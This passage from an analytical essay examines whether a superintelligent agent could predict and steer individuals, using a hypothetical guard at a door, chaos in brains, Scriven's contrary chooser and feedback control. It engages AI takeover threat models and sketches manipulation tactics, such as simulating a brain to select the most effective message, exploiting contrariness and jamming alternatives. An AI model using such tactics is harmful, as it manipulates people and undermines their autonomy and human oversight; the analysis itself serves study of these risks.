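A model can be very accurate about a group but poor at predicting what each member will do. If 700 of 1,000 people will agree to a request, a model based only on the 70% figure can forecast the total almost perfectly, but it can't identify the 300 who will refuse. An agent that needs one particular judge to agree would still not know whether she is one of the 300.

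### Predicting a change of mind

A steering agent also has to predict how a person will respond to its own influence. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested how well language models can do this. Each of 1,035 participants in Britain and the United States picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100. They then discussed the question with OpenAI's GPT-4o for five to ten turns and rated the statement again. In four of the six versions of the experiment, the researchers gave the chatbot a hidden goal, either harmful or meant to benefit the user, and told it to use manipulative tactics.

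Four language models then read each conversation and the person's first rating, and predicted the second rating. Their predictions of how far people moved correlated with the actual movement at 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o did best, with a typical error of about 20 points. The movements had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so GPT-4o would score a little under 0.2 on the scale used in the Fragile Families Challenge, much like the best forecasts of school grades.

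The models look less accurate when compared with a forecaster who always predicts no change. People's ratings moved by nearly 16 points on average, in either direction, so that forecaster would have missed by the same amount. GPT-4o missed by 14.3 points on average and Llama-3.1-70B, from Meta, by 16.6. The other two models did about as well as predicting no change.

When Shen and colleagues gave the forecasting models each participant's demographic details and personality scores, only DeepSeek-V3.1 improved noticeably. Existing tools for detecting manipulation did worse than the forecasting models, because a conversation can be full of manipulative language without changing anyone's mind. Only one of the tools' measures, a rating of overall persuasiveness, had a clear relationship with how much people changed their minds, and that relationship was weak.

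GPT-4o's correlation rose to 0.54 when the chatbot combined personal information with a harmful goal. All four models did worst when the chatbot combined personal information with a benign goal, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.34. Shen and colleagues suggest that blunter tactics have more predictable effects. If so, an agent might have to choose between subtlety and predictability, though one comparison among six versions is weak evidence.

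The task was in one way easier than steering, because the models read the whole conversation, including the participant's replies, whereas a steering agent has to choose its words before it sees the response. But none of the models had special training for the task, and much stronger ones have since appeared. People also don't place a slider in the same spot each time, so part of the 20-point error may be noise that no model could predict.

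### What a superintelligence could add

With the same data, a superintelligence could remove only the learning error, and nobody knows what share of the error in these tests it accounts for. In the Fragile Families data, it might be a large share. Lundberg and colleagues see no evidence that anyone now has the expert knowledge to pick out a few variables that would predict a life accurately, and doubt that anyone ever will. A superintelligence that had studied millions of other lives might have that knowledge. It might also infer facts the survey didn't record, such as the presence of a helpful neighbour, from those it did. But it could not have worked out from a survey taken when Charles was nine that he would spend one term in the basement.

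Even large gains in *R*² would leave large errors. If a superintelligence raised the best *R*² for grades from 0.2 to 0.4, its typical error would still be 77% of the error from guessing the average. It would need an *R*² of 0.75 to bring its error down to half the error from guessing the average. Location histories give a better idea of the possible gain, because the simple rule was right 70% of the time and the ceiling was 93%. Even a superintelligence could therefore add at most 23 percentage points using those histories alone.

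Far more data would make more accurate forecasts possible but would not guarantee them, because each new variable multiplies the combinations that a model has to learn about. A company whose system talks to hundreds of millions of people has an advantage over a survey team because it gets both data on more people and more detail about each of them. It can also keep its information up to date, so it does not have to forecast as far ahead.

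The kind of data may matter as much as the amount. *Large language models predict cognition and education* found that language models using people's essays predicted their cognitive ability and education about as well as genetic data or expert assessment did, or better. The people were all born in Britain in 1958, so the result may not hold for today's pupils. Cognitive ability and education are also far more stable than a decision made on one evening. Still, the result suggests that a person's writing can reveal things that demographic details leave out, and chatbot users write a lot.

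Measuring the guard's brain could reveal things that no record of his past behaviour contains, such as whether he is tired, whether he recognises the agent's voice, and whether he believes what he has just heard. An agent limited to text would not have these measurements. A brain scan also can't reveal events that haven't yet reached his brain, such as a phone call his wife is about to make. Outside events have little time to interfere with a choice he will make within the next second, so how accurately it could be predicted would depend mainly on how precisely the scan captured the state of his brain and how quickly noise and small measurement errors grew.

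## Chaos and noise as limits on predicting a brain

A scan of the guard's brain would contain small errors, even if it were far finer than any existing machine could make. In many systems, such errors hardly grow. An astronomer who misjudges the Moon's position by a metre today will be wrong by about a metre tomorrow. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially until the forecast is no better than a guess.

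### The prediction horizon

Let δ be the error in measuring a system's starting state. John D. Cook, a consultant in applied mathematics, gives δ exp(λ*t*) as the bound on the uncertainty after a time *t*. Here exp is the exponential function, and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which nearly identical states separate. If Δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, the forecast stays useful until δ exp(λ*t*) reaches Δ. Solving for *t* gives the prediction horizon,

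*t* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Physicists call 1/λ the Lyapunov time. Over that time an error grows by a factor of about 2.7.

Better measurement extends the forecast only slightly, because forecast length grows with the logarithm of precision. Measuring the starting state a million times more precisely adds ln(1,000,000), or about 14, Lyapunov times, which is about 20 doublings of the error. If errors double every second, the forecast extends 20 seconds further, and another millionfold improvement adds only 20 more.

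Even this assumes that the forecaster has the right equations. Researchers at NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, tested that assumption on the logistic map, a very simple chaotic system with one adjustable number. They found that with even the slightest error in that number, finer measurement could no longer extend the prediction horizon indefinitely (*Study showing how small errors in observations and models can impact predictability*). Turbulent fluids may be worse. Palmer (2024) explains in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* that their horizon seems to be fixed however small the initial error, even though the equations contain no randomness. Nobody knows whether brains have a fixed horizon of this kind.

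### Pinball and the argument from low ceilings

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculated the prediction horizon for an idealised pinball machine. Three round disks, each 2 cm in radius, stand 5 cm apart in a triangle, and a ball bounces among them without friction. If two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart, the disk's curvature makes them strike it at angles that differ by at least *d*/*R*, where *R* is its radius. The bounce doubles this difference, so the balls are at least 2*Ld*/*R* apart after crossing the gap *L* to the next disk. With these measurements, each bounce multiplies the separation by at least 5.

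An initial error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, therefore grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than a disk's radius, so if two balls started an atom's width apart, one could hit the middle of a disk that the other missed. A player who could place the ball only to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict its path for just three or four bounces. Placing it a million times more precisely would extend the prediction by fewer than nine bounces.

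Heninger overstates the limit when he adds that quantum mechanics forbids anything better than atomic precision. For a steel ball of about 80 grams, the uncertainty principle would in theory allow much finer placement, enough to predict a little over 20 bounces. That is only about ten more than atomic precision allows, so his point still holds.

Heninger and Johnson (2023) wrote *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. They imagined a superintelligence with unlimited thinking power and memory, but subject to the laws of physics. It could predict the ball's path among the disks little better than humans can, because nobody can predict it well. If some human behaviour is as hard to predict as the ball, even this superintelligence could not foresee how a person would respond to everything it might say. Heninger and Johnson infer that this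 would make precise, long-term control of that person harder.

The inference has a gap, because people can play pinball well without predicting long chains of bounces. As Heninger acknowledges, good players catch the ball on the flippers and send it up ramps where its path is predictable, so most of the chaos never affects them.

### Evidence for chaos in the brain

To apply the argument to people, Heninger and Johnson needed evidence that brains amplify tiny disturbances, which they gathered in AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023). Heat keeps atoms in random motion, and quantum effects add more randomness. If molecules, cells, networks and the whole brain each amplified disturbances from the level below, this randomness could change what a person does. If any level averaged the disturbances out, they wouldn't affect the levels above it. Computer chips have a level like this, because engineers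 design each bit to stay at 0 or 1 despite the random motion of its atoms.

Chaos appears at several levels of the nervous system. In a group of connected neurons from a guinea pig's brainstem, uncertainty doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds, so a millionfold gain in precision would extend a prediction by only 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. When researchers flashed a light at salamander and human retinas fewer than nine times a second, every flash produced the same response. As the rate increased, the response repeated only every second flash, then every fourth, and above 15 flashes a second it became chaotic. Activity in the part of a rabbit's brain that handles smell is normally chaotic, but it settles into a regular rhythm when the rabbit encounters a smell it has learned.

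The evidence for chaos in the whole brain is weaker. Researchers disagree about whether electrical recordings from the scalp show chaos during normal activity, because some kinds of noise look similar. Recordings of epileptic seizures give clearer evidence, with uncertainty doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

From such figures, AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) concludes that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy physically possible would stop matching it within about a second. This confuses the Lyapunov time with the prediction horizon. At the rate measured in seizures, an error of one part in a million would take 20 doublings, or 6 to 10 seconds, to grow as large as the measured quantity. A limit of under a second may well be right for the firing of individual cells, where errors grow much faster. But seizures are an abnormal brain state, and nobody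 has a comparable figure for a person deciding whether to unlock a door.

The chain also seems to be missing a step at the level of large molecules. Quantum effects help plants capture sunlight and appear to help some birds sense the Earth's magnetic field, but AI Impacts knows of no evidence of anything similar in the human brain. Ordinary heat may still create enough noise, because it makes the connections between neurons unreliable.

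### Unreliable synapses and extra spikes

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. When a spike reaches a synapse, the junction with another neuron, it may or may not release the chemical that carries the signal across. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) put the chance of release at a synapse between two large neurons of a common type at about 50% in slices of brain tissue, and cite an estimate of about 10% in a living animal. Release involves so few molecules that their random behaviour does not average out.

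This noise is a bigger problem for a forecaster than chaos alone. Chaos enlarges errors already in the measurement, but noisy synapses add new ones afterwards, so even a forecast from a perfect scan of the guard's brain would soon become inaccurate.

The effect of an extra or missing spike depends on how the rest of the brain responds to it. *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (London, Roth and colleagues, 2010) reports that, in the part of a rat's cortex that receives signals from its whiskers, one extra spike in one neuron produced about 28 more in the neurons it connects to. If each of those produced another 28, and nothing offset them, the sixth round would contain nearly 500 million extra spikes. Activity in healthy cortex does not grow like this, so most of the extra spikes must be offset by missing spikes elsewhere, which changes the pattern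 of activity but leaves its overall level much the same.

London and colleagues calculated that this amplification causes random voltage swings of 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts in each neuron, and that these swings carry no information. They concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on how often neurons fire, since exact timing would be too unreliable. If so, the details that are hardest to predict also matter least to what the animal does.

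Nolte and colleagues examined the same question in a computer model of a small piece of rat cortex, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. They saved the model's state and restarted it twice, changing only the random numbers that decided whether each synapse worked. Within 20 milliseconds, the voltages in the two runs were more than half as far apart as in unrelated runs. They then held the random numbers fixed and added a single spike. The two runs still became completely different, but more slowly. They also became completely different after a nudge that shifted most spikes by less than a twentieth of a millisecond.

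But when the researchers fed in signals recorded during whisker movements, some neurons fired at almost exactly the same moments in every run. These signals arrived through at most 7% of the connections onto neurons in the layers they studied, and the surrounding network strengthened the response. The two runs' voltages still diverged as quickly as before, so a network can be chaotic in its details and still respond reliably to outside input.

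Recordings from live mice also suggest that the cortex can be less noisy than it looks. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues tracked the animals' whisker movements closely and found that responses to touch often varied as little as is theoretically possible (*Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, 2015). Some of what looks like noise in other experiments may therefore come from movements or moods the experimenters did not record.

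The brain thus seems to damp or amplify a disturbance depending on what it is doing. The evidence comes mostly from rodent sensory areas, which have to represent the world accurately. Areas involved in evaluating a request might be noisier, or might average over far more neurons.

### From neurons to decisions

Many microscopic brain states lead to the same act, so a forecaster can be wrong about nearly every spike and still predict the act correctly. For example, a man who is asked his name gives the same answer whichever of his synapses happen to fail. *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network* describes a small-scale version of this in a model network. Weak noise shifted the spikes noticeably but barely affected the accuracy of the network's output. Noise 30 times stronger changed the whole pattern of firing but increased the output errors only modestly.

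Small disturbances in the brain can sometimes affect behaviour. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks* cites experiments in which rodents detected the stimulation of a single neuron in the cortex. But the stimulus was a rapid train of spikes, a much larger disturbance than one synapse failing to transmit a signal.

Noise may decide between two evenly matched options, but it will rarely change the result when the evidence strongly favours one. Webb, Rolls and colleagues (2011), in *Noise in Attractor Networks in the Brain*, simulated a decision as a network that starts in a neutral state and settles into one of several stable patterns of firing. The nearly random timing of spikes helps to push such a network out of its neutral state.

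A simple model shows how much this matters for reliability. In it, the guard opens the door whenever *m* plus noise is above zero, where *m* is the strength of his inclination to open it and the noise in his decision follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The chance that he opens the door is then Φ(*m*/σ), where Φ is the same function as in the six sigma formula.

| Inclination (*m*/σ) | Chance that he opens the door |
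|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 97.7% |
| 3 | 99.87% |
| 4.5 | 99.9997% |

An agent that knew the guard's inclination exactly and nothing about the noise could do no better than a coin toss in the top row, but would reach six sigma in the bottom row. Noise therefore allows near-perfect prediction only for decisions that are not at all close. Nobody has measured *m*/σ for a request like this one, and the bottom row depends heavily on the assumption of a bell curve, which may not hold for rare events.

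A similar point weakens AI Impacts' argument about manipulation. An agent might simulate a person's brain, try many messages on the simulation and send whichever one worked. AI Impacts considers this impossible if nobody can emulate a particular brain. But the agent does not need to predict the one future that will actually happen. It could run an imperfect simulation a thousand times for each message, varying the random numbers at the synapses. If the simulated guard opened the door in 990 runs after one message and in 400 after another, the agent would know which to send, even though it could not say how the real guard would respond.

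Such a simulator could also run the 880,000 trials needed for a six sigma claim, because it could reset the guard after each one. But if it modeled his inclination incorrectly, more trials would repeat the error.

AI Impacts accepts that people's behaviour may be statistically predictable, but warns that the statistics could also change chaotically. It compares a detailed brain simulation to a weather forecast, which after about ten days is less accurate than the historical average for that place and season. A person's ordinary intuitions about other people might beat a brain simulation in the same way. This objection applies to a single run of the simulation, but many runs can be averaged, as good weather forecasters do. People's movements in phone records are also regular, which suggests that the statistics of daily life don't usually change from one moment to the next.

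### The cost of measuring and simulating a brain

Even if chaos were no obstacle, the agent would still need to simulate the brain. AI Impacts lists estimates of the computing power this would require, in arithmetic operations per second. The estimates vary enormously depending on how much of the brain's detail matters.

| What the simulation has to include | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Synapses and the firing rates of neurons | 10¹² to 10¹⁷ |
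| Some of the more complex behaviour within each neuron | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ |
| Proteins and the fine structure of cells | about 10²¹ |
| The random motion of molecules | 10⁴³ |

Most neuroscientists in an informal poll by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom guessed between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ operations per second. The largest scientific supercomputers perform about 10¹⁸ operations per second, which is enough for the first row of the table, but the last row would take about 10²⁵ such machines.

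Which row is right depends partly on chaos. AI Impacts argues that if single neurons or proteins amplify disturbances, a simulation cannot treat them as simple units and has to include finer detail. That is true for reproducing exactly what one brain will do, but less clear for an agent that wants only probabilities. If the finer detail only adds randomness, the simulation can use random numbers instead.

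Measurement may be the harder problem. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have known since 1986 how they connect, but AI Impacts reported in 2023 that nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm. Lack of funding is part of the reason, but a wiring diagram also leaves out much of what a simulation needs, such as how strongly each neuron affects the next. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) treats recording the brain's activity and reconstructing its structure as separate tasks from simulating it. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 2.7 million times as many as the model that Nolte and colleagues built.

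The agent also needs the guard to survive the measurement so that he can open the door, but current methods of tracing every synapse work on preserved tissue. A scan of his living brain would need to be fast as well as detailed, because a scan that took a whole second would mix together states that had long since diverged. Cruder models based on what he says and does avoid most of these problems, but tests have already shown that such models make errors.

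### Which forecasts chaos rules out

AI Impacts describes a kind of story people tell about superintelligence, in which a confined AI says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in her next conversation. This sets off a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with the AI in control of the world. Chaos is a very strong objection to any such plan if the AI has to fix every step in advance. The chain would depend on traffic, weather and many people's decisions that could easily go either way. Selz and Craig report in *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that in conventional simulations, tiny disturbances affect even the largest weather patterns after about two weeks. A storm that delays a train can change whom the listener meets, however well the AI understands her.

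For the same reason, no agent could forecast exactly what the guard will be saying and doing at a given minute next year. It could still be almost certain that he will speak the same language and know his own name. It might also predict his answer to a request tonight, unless he is almost equally inclined to say yes or no.

Chaos also does not rule out a plan that the agent keeps revising, because the agent needs forecasts only as far as the next revision. This is part of why *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts limits on prediction but denies that they would keep a superintelligence from outwitting humanity. AI Impacts allows that people might be unpredictable and still controllable, if the disturbances that matter come from their surroundings rather than their brains. Its conclusion that nobody could completely control a human brain concerns the brain's detailed activity,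 and an agent that only wants a person to open a door, for example, can leave nearly all of that activity uncontrolled.

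## Whether a person can defeat a prediction by learning of it

Suppose the agent tells the guard that he will open the door tonight, and the guard resolves to keep it shut to prove the agent wrong. If he keeps it shut, the prediction fails, however good the agent's model of him was. Several philosophers have asked whether this stubbornness limits prediction in a way that no amount of knowledge could overcome.

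### Scriven's contrary chooser

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that a person can defeat a prediction even if the predictor doesn't reveal it. He called a person contrapredictive if proving the predictor wrong is worth more to them than the difference between their best and worst options. For example, if a guard values keeping a door shut at 5 and opening it at 2, he is contrapredictive when proving the predictor wrong is worth more than 3 to him.

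Applied to the guard, the argument has three premises:

1. He is able to open the door or keep it shut, and he chooses whichever serves his aims better.
2. He is contrapredictive towards this agent.
3. He knows all the information behind the agent's forecast, and has time to work out what it implies before he chooses.

Suppose the information implies that the guard will open the door. He works this out, knows that the agent has too, and keeps the door shut. If the information implies that he will keep it shut, he opens it. Scriven concluded that the information must imply either a false forecast or none at all. Social scientists already knew that publishing a forecast can make it false, but they could avoid this by keeping the forecast secret. Secrecy fails against this guard, because he can work out the forecast himself.

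Scriven used a simple experiment to defend the claim that people can defy any forecast. A predictor announces which way Scriven will turn his head, and Scriven turns it the other way. Repeating the experiment addresses the objection that the predictor guessed wrong and that a correct forecast would have been impossible to defy. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have said, so the chance that none of ten guesses matched is 1 in 1,024.

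The premise about the guard's knowledge is much harder to satisfy. Scriven accepted that a predictor can succeed if the target is wrong about what the predictor knows. He added that a predictor with secret information should save it until the gain is very large, because using the information may reveal it. An agent that needs the door open only once could save its secret information for that occasion.

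### How much calculation each side can do

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), the philosopher David Lewis and Jane Richardson point out that Scriven assumed, without saying so, that the predictor and the guard could both finish their calculations. The predictor's failure shows nothing about predictability in principle unless it can do enough calculation to finish its forecast, and the guard must be able to finish reconstructing that forecast. Each calculation has to take account of the other, so the amount each side needs depends on how much the other does.

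A rough model shows why this is doubtful. Suppose that simulating someone's reasoning takes at least one step more than the reasoning itself. An agent then needs at least 1,001 steps to simulate a guard who thinks for 1,000. The guard would need at least 1,002 steps to simulate that agent, but he has only 1,000. With 2,000 steps, he could defeat this agent, but not one with 2,001. Under these assumptions, the guard and the agent can never both finish simulating each other.

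The agent can't solve this problem by reversing its forecast. Lewis and Richardson explain that a guard who can reconstruct the whole calculation will include any reversals and defy the final forecast.

They accept that for any predictor there could be someone able to defy it, and that for any person there could be a predictor able to forecast their choice. But Scriven's argument needs one person who could defy every possible predictor. Giving the guard unlimited time to think doesn't fix the argument, because against an equally patient agent he might have to think forever.

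This reply succeeds against Scriven's general claim, and it favours a superintelligence, which could do far more calculation than the guard. The reply does not help an agent that announces its forecast, because the guard then has nothing to calculate.

### MacKay's logical indeterminacy

Donald MacKay, a British brain researcher, was more concerned with what a person has reason to believe about their own future. In *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), he imagined a scientist who could fully describe a man's brain. He assumed that a change in what the man believes involves a change in the man's brain. A full description would therefore include the part of the brain that changes if the man comes to believe the description, so his believing it would make it out of date. The scientist can't correct for this in advance, because the corrected description would be accurate only if the brain were already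 in the state that believing it would produce.

MacKay called such a description "logically indeterminate" for the man it describes. The man would be wrong to believe it, although an onlooker who kept it from him could be right to believe it.

MacKay, in *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, applied the same idea to a choice between porridge and prunes at breakfast. An observer offering the person an infallible forecast would have to allow for the effect of the forecast, then for the effect of that allowance, and so on endlessly. MacKay conceded that a silent observer with unlimited powers of calculation and knowledge of everything that might affect the choice could forecast it accurately if the brain follows deterministic laws.

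The inference from predicting the state of a whole brain to predicting a choice of breakfast is weak. "You will choose porridge" states only one fact, and someone who likes porridge and doesn't mind being predictable may read it and still choose porridge. An observer could also have foreseen that reaction. MacKay accepted a similar point about breathing. Reading a description of his own breathing may change a man's breathing rate, but a scientist can calculate the effect and write a description that will be accurate once the man has read it.

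A more modest version of the claim survives. MacKay's *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (1970) holds that a forecast deserves "unconditional assent" if anyone who accepts the theory and data behind it must also accept the forecast, as with the date of an eclipse. The guard doesn't have to accept a forecast that he can still falsify. But this doesn't limit what an agent can know if it keeps its forecast from him.

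MacKay (1985), in *Machines, Brains, and Persons*, extended the argument to conversation. When two people talk openly, each one's thinking includes a picture of the other's, so no complete forecast of the pair can be true independently of what they think of it. An agent talking to the guard would face this problem, since its next reply is part of what it has to forecast. The problem may not matter much, because the agent needs to know only whether the guard will open the door, not everything the two of them will think.

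### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

The economists Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, had already offered a way to end this kind of regress. As Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains, their model makes the outcome *p* depend on the published forecast *P*:

*p* = *R*(*P*).

The forecast comes true if *R*(*P*) = *P*, which makes *P* a fixed point of *R*. At least one fixed point exists if *R* is bounded and continuous (without jumps).

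Suppose a newspaper forecasts the percentage of commuters who will drive over a bridge, and some readers avoid the bridge if they expect it to be busy. If a forecast of 0% brings 80% of commuters to the bridge, and each extra percentage point in the forecast keeps 0.6% of commuters away, then a forecast of *P*% brings *R*(*P*) = 80 − 0.6*P* percent. A forecast of 80% brings only 32%. Revising it to 32% brings 60.8%, and revising it to 60.8% brings 43.5%. The errors shrink each time, and the revisions approach 50%, which is correct because 80 − 0.6 × 50 = 50. The newspaper can also find this forecast without the revisions by solving *P* = 80 − 0.6*P*.

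The same approach works for any percentage that changes without jumps as its forecast changes. The actual percentage can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%, so it must equal the forecast at some point from 0% to 100%.

Finding that point may be difficult because, as Palacio-Vera notes, the forecaster must know *R*, including how far people will believe the announcement. Jordan found in *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

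A contrary guard with only two options has no fixed point, meaning no prediction that stays true once he hears it. If the agent announces that he will open the door, he keeps it shut, and if it announces that he will keep it shut, he opens it. He has no intermediate act that the agent could correctly announce.

Announcing a probability helps only if the person responds smoothly to it. If his chance of opening a door falls steadily from 100% to 0% as the announced chance rises from 0% to 100%, an announcement of 50% is correct. But suppose he always opens the door when the announced chance is below 50% and never does otherwise. Then every announcement is wrong, because his actual chance jumps from 100% to 0% at 50% and never equals the announced one. Scriven thought that some elections have a similar jump, because the predicted winner changes when a forecast passes 50%, and some voters may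 switch sides in response.

People who copy one another create the opposite situation, in which several forecasts can come true. Palacio-Vera calls them "trackers" and gives bank runs as an example. If savers withdraw their money whenever they expect most others to, the forecasts "everyone will withdraw" and "nobody will withdraw" will each come true if the savers believe it. A trusted forecaster could therefore steer the savers by choosing which one to publish, without making a false forecast.

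### Determinism and the paradox of predictability

Determinism is the view that the present state of the world and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later. It seems to imply that a good enough predictor could foresee any act, but the contrary guard defeats every forecast he hears. Takács argues that this paradox rules out an omniscient predictor and makes determinism self-contradictory.

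Two simple machines show why that conclusion goes too far. One prints a 0 or a 1 as its forecast of what the other will print. The other reads the forecast and prints the opposite digit. Both follow fixed rules, yet the forecasting machine is always wrong. An engineer who knows both designs can predict both digits, as long as the engineer's forecast doesn't reach the machines. The paradox therefore limits what a predictor can correctly tell the thing it is predicting, but doesn't make the behaviour any less determined.

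Scriven also rejected the idea that determinism implies total predictability. He noted that even a contrary person with *n* options can prove at most *n* − 1 predictors wrong if each predicts a different option. If one predictor says the guard will open the door and another says he won't, one of them will be right.

### Keeping quiet, or saying the opposite

An agent that wants the door open can keep its forecast to itself, though its behaviour may still reveal it. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurer refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record, and the driver, realising that the insurer expects another accident, may take more care. Similarly, a guard who sees a van waiting outside his door might infer that someone expects him to open it.

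The agent can also exploit the guard's contrariness. If he always does the opposite of what he hears, the agent can tell him that he would never dare open the door. He will then open it, as the agent privately predicted, even though this makes its announcement false. With two options, a perfectly contrary person is as easy to steer as a perfectly obedient one. If he defies only 95% of such remarks, the agent succeeds 95% of the time, which is useful but far from six sigma.

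An agent can steer a contrary person by predicting the opposite of what it wants her to do, but this works less well when she has more options. If the agent tells her which of ten roads she will take, it rules out only that road and leaves nine. She can also resist by trying to work out what the agent wants instead of reacting to what it says. But she then has to reconstruct the agent's reasoning, and a superintelligence would be much better at reconstructing hers.

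### Tossing a coin

The guard can avoid that contest by letting a coin decide. Game theorists study this defence in a game called matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. Suppose the agent wins if the choices match and the guard wins if they differ. If the agent plays heads with probability *a* and the guard independently plays heads with probability *h*, the agent wins with probability

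*ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*).

If the person plays heads 50% of the time, the agent wins 50% of the time whatever it does, so a superintelligence would do no better than a child. If the person plays heads 60% of the time, an agent that always plays heads wins 60% of the time.

The agent must be unable to influence or predict the coin toss, which rules out an app on a phone it controls. The guard also has to act on the result, so the defence may fail if the agent can talk to him after the toss. Scriven suggested a quantum device for anyone who fears that an ordinary coin or die is predictable.

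People who simply try to be random usually leave patterns, such as switching between heads and tails too often. If the guard switches 60% of the time, an opponent who always bets on a switch wins 60% of the time, even if the guard plays heads exactly half the time. Scriven thought it comparatively easy to invent a mental procedure as unpredictable as a roulette wheel, and he may be right if the procedure is a careful one.

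Choosing at random is a stronger defence against prediction when there are more options. In Scriven's example, the Soviets attack one of two American cities. If they choose at random and the defenders put all their missiles at one city, the defenders have a 50% chance of picking the right city and a 75% chance of stopping the attack if they do, which gives 37.5% overall. With five possible targets, their overall chance would drop to 15%.

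A person can prevent six sigma control with very little randomness. If a person leaves a yes-or-no decision to a fair coin, an agent trying to steer that decision fails half the time. If the person did this with only one decision in 100,000, the agent would fail at least five times per million decisions, which is more than the 3.4 failures six sigma allows.

This defence can leave whoever relies on the guard far worse off, because a guard who would otherwise always refuse would open the door half the time if he used a coin. A predictable guard can also resist control. In the fairer test of control, where chance picks the agent's goal, a guard who refuses every night holds the agent to 50%, just as a coin does. A coin protects him because it makes his choice independent of the agent, and a firm rule can do the same if he keeps to it.

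When no firm rule will work, flipping a coin is useful for choosing between options of similar value, such as which of two corridors to patrol first, but much less useful for a judge deciding a case or a patient considering surgery. By Scriven's definition, a person must value being unpredictable more than the difference between their best and worst options, and few important decisions meet that condition.

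## Steering by feedback instead of by forecast

With practice, a person can balance a metre-long pole on a fingertip for minutes without knowing where it will end up. They watch which way it tips and move the finger under it. Forecasting the pole's motion is hard. If it starts at rest a tenth of a degree from vertical and the finger stays still, it will lean by ten degrees about 1.4 seconds later. Once it is falling, its lean doubles roughly every 0.18 seconds, so measuring the starting angle a million times more precisely would extend the forecast by only 3.6 seconds.

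Engineers call this closed-loop control, or feedback, because each action depends on what the system has just done. Open-loop control follows a plan fixed in advance, like a timer that switches the heating on at six whatever the temperature. An agent that sends the guard a letter uses open-loop control. One that talks to him can adjust each sentence to his last reply, so it only needs to predict how he will respond to the next sentence.

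Feedback can make long plans much more reliable. The twenty-step plan with 95% success at each step works only 36% of the time if any failure ends it, but 90% of the time if the agent notices the failures and repairs nine in ten of them. That is still far from six sigma, which would require repairs to fail no more than about 3.4 times per million.

### Controlling a chaotic system

The same approach works on some chaotic systems. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed that small, well-timed corrections can hold such a system in regular motion. Their method relies on unstable periodic orbits, which are cycles that the system would repeat forever if it started exactly on one, but which it leaves after the slightest disturbance. A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many of them. The method has six steps:

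1. Record the system for long enough to find some of these cycles. The controller doesn't need the system's equations, only repeated measurements of one variable.
2. Choose the cycle that gives the best behaviour.
3. Measure how fast the system moves away from that cycle, and how a small change in some adjustable setting shifts the cycle.
4. Wait until the system wanders close to the cycle by itself.
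5. Change the setting just enough to put the system on a path that leads back to the cycle.
6. Measure again on the next pass, and correct again.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, applied the method to the logistic map,

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *r* *x*ₙ(1 − *x*ₙ),

where *x*ₙ is the state at step *n*, a number between 0 and 1, and *r* is the adjustable setting. With *r* at 3.7825 the state jumps about chaotically. But if it ever equals 1 − 1/*r*, about 0.7356, it stays there. This is the simplest kind of cycle, and it is unstable, because each step multiplies a small error by about −1.78. An error of 0.001 grows to about 0.1 in eight steps.

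At each step, the controller measures the error and adds seven times that amount to *r*. After an error of 0.001, it raises *r* by 0.007, which makes the next error about −0.0004 instead of −0.0018. The controller acted only when the state was between 0.725 and 0.745, so it never changed *r* by more than 2%. It held the state near 0.7356 from step 50 to step 150. The chaos returned as soon as Touchette and Lloyd switched the controller off.

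The method has limits that matter for steering people. It stabilises cycles that the system already has, and Ott and colleagues did not expect small corrections to create very different ones. The controller must also wait for the system to come close to the chosen cycle, and halving the maximum correction more than doubles the average wait. Random noise can then knock the system out of control, and the wait begins again. Ott and colleagues considered the method effective if the system spent most of its time under control, which is a much lower standard than six sigma.

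They also pointed out that chaos can help a controller. A chaotic system passes close to many different cycles, and small corrections can hold it to any of them. Small corrections barely affect a system that already repeats one stable cycle. If people are at all similar, a guard who wavers from night to night would be easier to steer than one with rigid habits, despite being harder to predict.

### Trading speed against foresight

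*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* uses this possibility to answer arguments from unpredictability. It quotes a remark it attributes to the mathematician John von Neumann, "What we cannot predict, we shall control", and gives the example of a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another. It swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can force it into a predictable upright position. This is open-loop control, because the vibration is the same whatever the pendulum does, and it works by making the system no longer chaotic. An agent could similarly steer a person by removing alternatives, for example by jamming every door except one.

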